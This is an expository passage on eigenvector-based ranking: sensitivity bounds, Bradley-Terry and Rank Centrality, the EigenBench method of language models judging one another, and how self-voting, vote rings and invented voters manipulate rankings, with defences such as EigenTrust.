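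Two items can swap places only if the total change is at least as large as the gap between them. B leads C by 0.1, so B stays ahead if every column changes by less than 0.065, meaning no expert moves more than about 3% of its vote. A stays ahead of B if no expert moves more than about 6%.

For two nearly separate peers with crossing votes of 0.001 and 0.002, c is 0.997 and the multiplier is 333. Swapping the two crossing votes changes each column by 0.002 and the scores by 0.667, which is again exactly the limit. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) gives the same multiplier for two peers, and half of it, 167, as the multiplier that limits the change in any single score.

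If two experts share no item, c is 1 and the formula gives no limit. Abbas and colleagues review bounds that still work in this case. If peers form a ring in which each keeps half its vote and gives a quarter to each neighbour, a single score can change by up to 2.5δ with 10 peers and 25δ with 100. If the peers instead exchange half their votes with one central peer, the limit is δ however many there are. A ranking's fragility depends more on the length of the chains between items than on the number of items.

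Damping limits the multiplier for every matrix. With a damping factor d, a change of δ in an expert's votes becomes dδ, and c is at most d, so the scores change by at most dδ/(1 − d). This bound is 5.67δ when d = 0.85 and δ when d = 0.5.

### Which judgements matter

The bound describes the worst case, and most errors change the scores by less. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014) point out in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* that scores can be extremely sensitive to some entries and insensitive to others.

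The effect of a small error depends on which judgement contains it. Suppose that A and B each divide their vote equally between A and B, and C and D each divide theirs equally between C and D, except that A gives 0.001 of its vote to C and C gives 0.002 of its vote to A. A and B together score 0.667. If B moves 0.001 of its vote from A to itself, no score changes by as much as 0.001. If B moves that 0.001 from A to C instead, the combined score of A and B falls to 0.500. Thiede and colleagues derive a separate limit for each entry in the matrix on how much an error there can change the scores. Computing these limits takes about as much computation as computing the scores.

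A simpler check is to leave out one expert at a time. In the peer setting, this means deleting the expert's row as well as its column and comparing the ratios between the remaining scores. For the original table of the three peers, the ratios are:

| Left out | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| A | | | 1.00 |
| B | | 2.50 | |
| C | 1.88 | | |

Without A, B and C tie, so B's lead over C depends entirely on A.

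Resampling estimates the effect of chance. We redraw each expert's votes at random, with replacement, from the votes it gave, then recompute the scores, and repeat this many times. Suppose the original table counts single citations, so that A and B give 10 references each and C gives 20. By a linear approximation, B's lead over C then has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The lead is 0.10, so C would come out ahead in roughly a quarter of the redraws. If the entries are in hundreds of citations, the standard deviation is 0.014 and C would almost never come out ahead. The multiplier is 1.54 in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the errors.

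When resampling, we should redraw units that vary independently. References in the same article are not independent of each other, so it is better to redraw whole articles, as König and colleagues did for economics journals. Resampling cannot reveal an error that all the experts share.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model describes how chance enters pairwise comparisons. Each item has a strength wᵢ above zero, and item i beats item j with probability

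wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ)

independently of all other comparisons. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. If X, Y and Z have strengths 3, 2 and 1, X beats Y 60% of the time and Z 75% of the time, and Y beats Z 67% of the time.

The odds that i beats j are wᵢ to wⱼ. A table of exact odds is therefore a consistent pairwise comparison matrix, and its Perron eigenvector gives the strengths wᵢ. Real data rarely give exact odds. For example, if one player wins all four meetings with another, the ratio of wins to losses is infinite.

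### Rank Centrality

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) avoids the infinite ratios by using shares of wins. In the layout used here, the method has four steps.

1. For every pair that has met, calculate sᵢⱼ, the share of its comparisons with j that i won.
2. Let D be the largest number of opponents that any item has.
3. Set Pᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ/D for pairs that have met and 0 for other pairs. Choose the diagonal entries so that every column sums to 1.
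4. Find the scores with r = Pr.

The method corresponds to a random walk. A walker at item j picks an opponent and moves there with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that j lost. Otherwise the walker stays at j.

If the win rates are exact, the strengths w solve the equation. The score that flows from j to i in one round is wⱼ × wᵢ/(D(wᵢ + wⱼ)). This expression is symmetric in i and j, so the same amount flows back from i to j. Every item therefore gains as much as it loses, and r = w does not change from round to round. If the comparisons connect all the items, P is irreducible and the solution is unique up to scale.

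The table compares three methods for X, Y and Z, using the exact win rates.

| Item | True score | Rank Centrality | Invariant method on win shares | Counting win shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.373 | 0.450 |
| Y | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.357 | 0.356 |
| Z | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.271 | 0.194 |

The invariant method redistributes each item's full vote to other items, however rarely the item loses. Rank Centrality leaves most of a strong item's vote with that item, as a diagonal entry in the matrix. The Rank Centrality scores equal those of Slutzki and Volij's fair-bets method applied to win shares.

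Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items whose strengths differed by a factor of up to 10, with each item compared to about 60 others. Rank Centrality's error fell in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of comparisons per pair. The other methods, including counting, the invariant method on win shares and the eigenvector of the win-loss ratios, had errors that more comparisons did not remove.

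### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose we choose the pairs at random so that each of n items has about m opponents, and compare each pair k times. Negahban and colleagues prove that the relative error of the scores is, with high probability, at most a constant times

b^(5/2) √(ln n/(mk))

where b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. The total number of comparisons is nmk/2, so the error vanishes if this total grows faster than n ln n. No method can manage with far fewer, because the randomly chosen pairs would then probably fail to connect all the items. They also prove that no method can push the worst-case error below a constant times 1/√(mk).

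The theorem is a poor guide to how many comparisons a particular ranking needs. If we set its constant to 8, which makes the probability of failure at most 10/n, it requires at least 640 ln n opponents per item. That is impossible with fewer than about 5,500 items, but the simulation worked well with 400. For a real data set, resampling is more informative.

If the pairs are not random, the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/g². The gap g is 1 minus the second-largest absolute eigenvalue of a random walk that moves at each step to a random item compared with the current one. The gap is small when the items form clusters that are rarely compared with each other, so someone who can choose the pairs should include comparisons that link the clusters.

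Extra comparisons can even make the ranking less accurate if they are in the wrong place. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, study data in which some pairs are more likely to meet than others, as when chess players mostly face compatriots. Such data contain at least as many comparisons as a uniform sample, but the extra ones can shrink the gap. They prove that if the gap stays above a constant, Rank Centrality's error for the worst-estimated item has the same upper bound as with random pairs. If the gap is smaller, giving the pairs suitable weights restores the bound when there are enough comparisons.

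Items with few comparisons are a separate problem. Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock car series. Rank Centrality placed P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although they had raced only once each and finished fourth on average. Mark Martin, who entered all 36 races, came fifth. A simple correction is to add ε imaginary wins to both sides of every pair, so that with ε = 1 a record of 4–0 counts as 5–1. With ε = 3, Jones fell to 11th and Pruett to 12th, and Martin and Tony Stewart took the top two places. The correction pulls every item with few comparisons towards the middle, whether its record is good or bad.

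### Comparison with maximum likelihood

The standard way to fit the Bradley-Terry model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Zermelo's procedure, which *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) restates, starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

wᵢ ← (wins of i) / Σⱼ (nᵢⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ))

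where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Lester Ford, which shows that this has a unique finite answer exactly when the matrix of wins is irreducible. The estimated strength of an unbeaten item grows without limit, and in Rank Centrality such an item absorbs the whole score.

Both methods compare the observed win shares with the expected ones. If every pair that met did so equally often, maximum likelihood solves

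Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ)) = 0

for every item i, where the sum runs over i's opponents. Rearranging Rank Centrality's equation gives

Σⱼ (wᵢ + wⱼ)(sᵢⱼ − wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ)) = 0

so Rank Centrality gives more weight to comparisons that involve strong items. This is inefficient, because those comparisons are not more informative.

In the simulations by Negahban and colleagues, Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood had almost the same average error, and Rank Centrality was about ten times faster. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, found that maximum likelihood needs the smallest possible number of comparisons to identify the best k items, while Rank Centrality needs more unless the strengths are all nearly equal. An earlier experiment missed this difference because its items had only two different strengths. In the 2020 paper's simulations, which used more varied strengths,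 maximum likelihood always did better, usually by a clear margin.

A second round removes the disadvantage. We run Rank Centrality once, divide each pair's entries by the sum of the two estimated strengths, and run it again. Fang and colleagues report that a two-step method of this kind is as accurate as maximum likelihood in large samples. Repeating the step until the estimated strengths stop changing gives the maximum likelihood estimate.

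All these methods assume that the model is right. The model describes n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities with only n − 1 independent numbers, and it cannot represent a cycle such as rock, paper, scissors. If the preferences form a cycle, more data make the estimates more precise, but no set of strengths reproduces the preferences.

### Language models that judge one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of noisy choices with the invariant method to measure how well language models follow a constitution, a written list of criteria for a value such as kindness. Reasonable judges can disagree about kindness, so there is no answer key, and the models judge one another.

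1. Two models answer the same prompt, usually a question from the internet forum AskReddit. They aren't told the criteria or that anyone will compare their answers.
2. A judge model, which isn't told who wrote the answers, comments on each one and then picks the better answer or declares a tie. It judges the pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie.
3. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength sⱼᵢ of model j in the eyes of judge i. The probability that i prefers j to k is proportional to sⱼᵢ, the probability of the opposite choice to sₖᵢ, and that of a tie to λᵢ√(sⱼᵢsₖᵢ), where λᵢ measures how readily i declares ties.
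4. The trust matrix contains the estimated probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all. This is proportional to sⱼᵢ + ½λᵢ Σₖ≠ⱼ √(sⱼᵢsₖᵢ).
5. The Perron eigenvector of the trust matrix gives the scores rⱼ. For N models, Chang and colleagues publish 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Nrⱼ), so an average model gets 1500 and one with twice the average score gets 1620.

Every entry in the trust matrix is positive, so the scores are unique. Ties make the columns more even. For example, if a judge gives three models strengths of 2, 1 and 1, they get 0.500, 0.250 and 0.250 of its vote when λ is 0, and 0.436, 0.282 and 0.282 when λ is 1.

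The main test ranked eight models from 2025 with about 30,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts per constitution. For kindness, the published scores ran from 1435 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1551 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means the top model's underlying score was about twice the bottom one's. The order depended on the constitution, and Kimi K2 came first for deep ecology, with 1603, but last for conservatism, with 1439. The models' ratings of themselves did little to predict their ranks. For kindness, Grok 4 gave itself full marks but came sixth, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated itself lowest but came third.

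In one of two tests that compare the scores with outside evidence, seven people, some of them authors, judged the same models' answers for kindness. The average distance between the trust columns of two different people was 0.366, and between a person and a model it was 0.313, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. Some of that gap may be noise, because each person's column rests on only about 400 judgements. The average for people also comes to 0.313 if it includes each person's distance of zero from themselves.

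The other test used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking by true accuracy by 12 swaps of neighbours, out of a maximum of 105. The method separated strong models from weak ones but ordered the best models less accurately. Kimi K2, third in accuracy, came eighth, while the six weakest models were in the right order except for one swap. Neither test compares the eigenvector with a plain average of the columns, so they are better evidence for the whole procedure than for weighting judges by their scores.

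Chang and colleagues also varied the inputs. When five models each wrote their own version of the conservatism constitution, scores had a standard deviation of at most 16 points across the versions, and no model benefited from its own wording. The choice of prompts mattered more:

| Prompts | Claude 4 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskReddit | 1530 | 1419 | 1567 | 1478 | 1468 |
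| AI risk dilemmas | 1538 | 1468 | 1543 | 1433 | 1493 |
| Chatbot prompts | 1460 | 1448 | 1568 | 1403 | 1559 |

GPT 4.1 drops from third place to last on both of the other sets, and Grok 4 gains 91 points on the chatbot prompts, though Chang and colleagues call the scores relatively consistent. Adding models can also reorder the existing ones. Among four models, Grok 4 led GPT 4.1 by 1501 to 1482, but adding two Claude models put GPT 4.1 ahead by 1487 to 1478.

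Sampling noise is much smaller than this. In a run with 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, Chang and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples and compared the scores. The difference shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size. By their fitted curve, two samples of 70,000 differ by about 0.03 in total, which is about 3% of a typical score, or 5 points on the published scale. Both samples came from the same prompts, so this check doesn't measure the effect of choosing different prompts. To measure that, we would have to redraw whole prompts or sets of prompts.

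The eigenvector step probably amplifies errors very little here. If the judges' columns differ by no more than about 0.31 in total, the shrinking factor is 0.16 and the multiplier is 1.2. The judgements themselves are the larger risk. Smaller models often favoured an answer because of its position. GPT 4.1 Nano, for example, chose whichever answer came first in both orders 42% of the time. This fell to 24% when Chang and colleagues made it comment on each answer before choosing. About a fifth of the judgements were still inconsistent, and turning them into ties hides the bias without recovering the missing preference.

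The procedure takes many model calls, five for each comparison. It also measures average behaviour, so a model that is usually kind but occasionally dangerous can score well. Finally, it assumes that models that follow a value better also judge it better. Chang and colleagues think this is likely for kindness but doubt it for plain speaking. To rely less on this assumption, they suggest distributing a fixed share of every judge's vote according to columns fitted to human judgements. This is damping with human preferences in place of the uniform vote.

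## What happens when experts gain from the result

So far we have assumed that experts value the items honestly, even if they make mistakes. In the peer setting, an expert can improve its own position by misstating its opinions.

### Landau's prize money

In Landau's counterexample to dividing prize money by his method, player 1 beats players 2 and 3. Players 2 and 3 each get 1/6 of the prize if they draw with each other, and nothing if 2 beats 3. They therefore have a reason to agree on a draw beforehand. The money comes out of player 1's share, though player 1 doesn't play in that game.

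Both matrices are reducible because player 1 never drops a point, so the Perron-Frobenius theorem doesn't guarantee a unique answer. With the draw, for example, (1, 0, 0) is also an eigenvector. Sinn and Ziegler explain that Landau gave player 3 a small part ε of the point from the game with player 1, and then let ε shrink to zero. For any ε above zero, both matrices are irreducible. If 2 beats 3, the equations for the scores x, y and z are:

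λx = y + (1 − ε)z

λy = z

λz = εx

The last two give y = εx/λ², and substituting everything into the first gives λ³ = ε + ε(1 − ε)λ. For small ε, λ is therefore close to the cube root of ε, and so is the ratio of player 2's score to player 1's. This shrinks to zero, but slowly:

| ε | Player 2's share after a draw | Player 2's share after a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.153 |
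| 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.085 |
| 0.000001 | 0.167 | 0.010 |

A win is worth only as much as the loser's score, and player 3's score collapses when he loses. If player 3 takes a tenth of a point from player 1, a win against him still has value.

### Voting for oneself

In the example with peers A, B and C, C's normalised column is (0.25, 0.30, 0.45). If C changes it to (0.15, 0.20, 0.65), the invariant scores go from 0.500, 0.300 and 0.200 to 0.446, 0.272 and 0.283, and C passes B. Column normalisation prevents C from gaining by inflating all its valuations, but it doesn't limit the share C gives itself.

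The random reader shows how far this can go. If C keeps a share s of its vote and divides the rest between A and B in the original proportions, the reader stays at C for 1/(1 − s) rounds per visit on average. He then spends 7.27 rounds elsewhere before he returns. C's score is therefore

1/(1 + 7.27(1 − s))

which is 0.2 for s = 0.45 and 0.93 for s = 0.99.

The obvious defence is to delete the self-votes. If three or more peers all value one another, the remaining matrix has loops of lengths 2 and 3, so it is primitive and repeated multiplication still converges. With only two peers, each one's whole vote goes to the other, so both score 0.5 whatever their valuations were, and repeated multiplication can alternate between two sets of scores.

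Deleting self-votes doesn't stop C from choosing strategically between A and B. *The invariant method can be manipulated* (2009) shows that a journal can raise its score by adding citations to other journals, and C can do this by favouring whichever peer sends votes back to it sooner. The gain here is tiny, since C scores 0.213 if it gives its whole vote to B and 0.210 if it gives it to A. But whichever of the two C votes for wins, even though C itself ranks lowest.

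In *The Intellectual Influence of Economic Journals*, Kóczy and Nichifor (2013) attribute the manipulability of both the invariant and Liebowitz-Palmer methods to a systematic bias, and propose corrected versions. In *The World Cup of Economics Journals*, Kóczy and Strobel replace the eigenvector with a tournament between journals, in which a journal can't improve its position by citing other journals more.

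### Voting rings and invented voters

Even after self-votes are deleted, peers can also trade votes. For example, B and C might each promise the other 90% of their vote and give A the remaining 10%. Alternatively, C might invent a fourth peer, F, give F 90% of its own vote, and have F vote only for C.

| Self-votes deleted | A | B | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 0.385 | 0.404 | 0.212 | |
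| B and C trade votes | 0.091 | 0.467 | 0.443 | |
| C invents F | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.440 | 0.396 |

F's vote is a self-vote in disguise, and it takes C from last place to first.

The formula for two peers also gives a ring's total score. If the ring sends a share x of its score to outsiders in each round, and the outsiders send a share y of theirs to the ring, the ring's total is y/(x + y). In the example y is 1, because A can vote only for B and C. B and C's promise lowers x from 0.625 to 0.1, which raises their total from 0.615 to 0.909.

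If y is zero and x is not, the ring scores zero. The invariant method therefore resists rings that nobody else votes for, but the counting method does not. Invented voters that receive no votes have no influence for the same reason. Uniform damping removes this protection because it gives every item, including invented ones, a basic score. With a damping factor of 0.85 and no self-votes, ten invented peers who vote for C raise its score from 0.226 to 0.254, even if C doesn't vote for them.

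### Gaming in citation rankings

Journals have produced citation patterns that look like self-voting and vote trading. Clarivate, which publishes journal impact factors, withholds them from journals with anomalous citations. It suppressed 33 journals for self-citation in 2020, 10 journals in 2021 and three in 2022 (Retraction Watch, 2024). It suppressed four in 2023 and 17 in 2024 (Retraction Watch, 2025). Four of the journals suppressed in 2025 had cited one another at an unusually high rate, which Clarivate calls citation stacking (Retraction Watch, 2025).

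These counts are a poor measure of cheating. They rose in 2024 partly because 7,200 journals were added to the reports, and Clarivate says it doesn't presume a motive. For self-citation, Clarivate's *Title Suppressions* lists how far each journal's rank shifts when self-citations are included. Anyone can run the same check on an eigenvector ranking by computing it with and without the diagonal.

Citation rings are harder to identify because, as Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026) point out in *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, honest research communities also cite one another densely. They therefore use language models to classify the purpose of each citation, such as using a method or acknowledging a paper in passing. They combine these classifications with the density and reciprocity of the citations to rank groups of papers for a person to inspect. *Can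 open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026) cites a finding that journals flagged by Clarivate receive citations from closer parts of the journal network.

Social Science Space describes "sneaked references", citations that a publisher adds to an article's electronic record but not to its text. They made up at least 9% of the recorded references in one publisher's journals, and one researcher gained more than 3,000 citations from them. No ranking method can correct for these references, so we have to check the data against the articles.

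*Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) describes the Eigenfactor, a journal score that discounts self-citations and weights citations by the prestige of the citing journal, as an attempt to counteract local citation loops. By the formula for rings, such weighting removes the gains of a ring that outsiders ignore, but a ring that receives some outside citations can still multiply their effect.

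### Pre-trusted peers

File-sharing networks face the same problem, because anyone can join and offer fake files. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, rank the users by one another's experience. Each user's valuation of another is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones, or zero if this is negative. After column normalisation, the scores solve

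r = (1 − a)Pr + ap

This is damping with a factor of 1 − a, except that the list p gives the vote normally spread evenly over everyone to only a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. Users who trust nobody also give their whole vote to these peers.

By the earlier formula for closed groups under damping, a group that has no pre-trusted members and keeps all its votes has the total

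R = f(1 − a)/a

where f is again the score that flows in per round. If no outsider votes for the group, it scores zero, however many members it invents. The table shows what C gains by keeping its whole vote when a is 0.15 and self-votes count.

| Rule | C votes honestly | C votes only for itself |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 0.200 | 1 |
| Uniform damping | 0.229 | 0.627 |
| A is pre-trusted | 0.152 | 0.416 |
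| C is pre-trusted | 0.365 | 1 |

Trusting A limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, since C still gets 5.67 times the score that A and B send it in each round. It also makes the scores less accurate. Even when everyone votes honestly, trusting A raises its score from 0.500 to 0.593. The last row shows why Kamvar and colleagues insist that no pre-trusted peer may belong to a malicious group. They recommend choosing very few, and leave open how to choose them. New users start with a score of zero, so the system sends some downloads to users without a reputation to let them earn one.

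In one of their simulations, malicious users made up as much as 70% of the network but didn't plan together in advance. About 10% of downloads were fake, and honest users' mistakes alone accounted for 5%.

The remaining weakness is the multiplier. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) report in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* that EigenTrust performs badly against "spies", who offer only genuine files but give all their trust to users who offer fake ones. The spies earn a large f and pass it on to those users. Donato and colleagues look for such users by running the calculation on the reversed votes, where a group that never votes for honest users can't be reached from the pre-trusted peers. They also note that attackers can respond by voting for a few honest users as well.

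EigenBench proposes a similar safeguard. It would reserve part of every judge's vote for human preferences, so people would take the role of the pre-trusted peers.

### Why no ordinary ranking removes the incentive

Altman and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, ask whether a ranking method can be weakly incentive compatible, meaning that no item can change its own position by changing its votes. Each item votes for any set of other items, and the method returns an order, possibly with ties. An item's position is the number of items ranked below it plus half the number tied with it, counting itself among the tied items.

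They assume that a method is minimally fair, which means that all items tie when nobody votes, and that it doesn't always return the same order. They then consider three further properties:

- Weak positive response. A new vote for an item never makes it lose ground to another item.
- Weak monotonicity. If everyone who votes for X also votes for Y, then Y ranks at least as high as X.
- Weak union. If we combine two groups that don't vote for each other, the order within each group stays the same.

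Some weakly incentive compatible methods satisfy one of these properties, but none satisfies two. None satisfies any of the stronger versions, such as requiring that a new vote move an item strictly above those it was tied with.

Two items are enough to prove the last case. Without votes, they tie and each has position 1. If the first votes for the second, the second must move ahead and the first drops to position ½, so the first does better by not voting.

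The methods that pass the test are useless in practice. One of them ties all items unless a particular voter supports a particular item, in which case that item goes to the top and another fixed item goes to the bottom. The voter stays in the middle either way. Damped PageRank, HITS and counting votes all fail the test. Counting fails because an item's own votes change its rivals' totals, which can change its rank even though its own total stays the same.

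The theorem rules out perfect protection, but a method might still come close. *Incentive-Compatible Classification* (Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz, 2020) studies how to select a top fraction of users from their reviews of one another. It gives limits on how well a method that is immune to strategic reviews can match the ideal selection. These limits depend on the size of the fraction and on how many reviews one user can write.

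### Dividing credit impartially

If participants care about their share of a fixed sum and not about their position, a rule can prevent them from gaining anything through their own reports. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) studies rules in which each participant reports only the ratios between the others' shares. It requires a rule to be impartial, meaning that nobody's report affects their own share, and consensual, meaning that if some division agrees with all the reports, the rule returns it.

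With three participants, there is exactly one such rule. A's share is

1/(1 + C's ratio to A according to B + B's ratio to A according to C)

and the other shares follow the same pattern. The reason is that A's share can depend only on what B and C report. Whatever they report, there is some report by A that would make all three agree, and the consensus requirement then fixes A's share.

In our example, A values B and C in the ratio 3 : 1, B values A and C in the ratio 5 : 2, and C values A and B in the ratio 5 : 6. These opinions all fit a division of 5 : 6 : 2 between A, B and C, so the shares are 0.385, 0.462 and 0.154. The invariant method without self-votes gives 0.385, 0.404 and 0.212 from the same opinions, so it is not consensual. When all opinions fit shares w, its scores are proportional to w(1 − w), which favours weak items.

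Now suppose C claims that A is twice as good as B. C's share stays at 0.154, but A's becomes 0.526 and B's 0.300. The shares add up to only 0.980, and nobody gets the rest. With three participants, the rule always wastes some of the money when the reports conflict.

With four or more, de Clippel and colleagues avoid the waste:

1. Divide the money into as many equal parts as there are participants, and assign each part to a different participant.
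2. For each part, ignore the report of the participant it is assigned to. Combine the remaining reports on each pair, for example by the geometric mean, and calculate everyone else's share with the same formula as before.
3. Give what is left of the part to the participant it is assigned to.

Nobody's report affects their own share, because the leftover depends only on the other reports. This would suit co-authors dividing credit for a paper, as long as there are at least four of them. However, two co-authors can still agree to favour each other. The method also gives nobody a reason to think hard about their report.

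### Combining several signals

Rules that are immune to invented voters must treat some participants differently from others. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, recalls a theorem by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation function is immune, where symmetric means that renaming the participants doesn't change the result. Some functions that start from trusted participants are immune. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be generally applicable, work without trusted parties and resist invented voters all at once.

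Prost proposes measuring reputation by several signals and using the lowest. A voting ring might raise the number of endorsements someone receives but not the number from outside their community, and then it gains nothing. The theorem assumes that each kind of manipulation changes the signals, and costs the manipulator, in proportion to its intensity. Then either some mix of manipulations raises every signal by more than it costs, and the gain is unlimited, or the net gain is at most the difference between the manipulator's highest and lowest honest signals. In the second case, someone with honest signals of 0.5 and 0.3 could gain at most 0.2.

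The protection therefore depends on choosing signals that no single trick can raise all at once. In Prost's simulations on synthetic data, invented identities and collusion rings lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale. But the lowest signal is also a cruder measure of honest participants, and their ranks matched their quality less closely.
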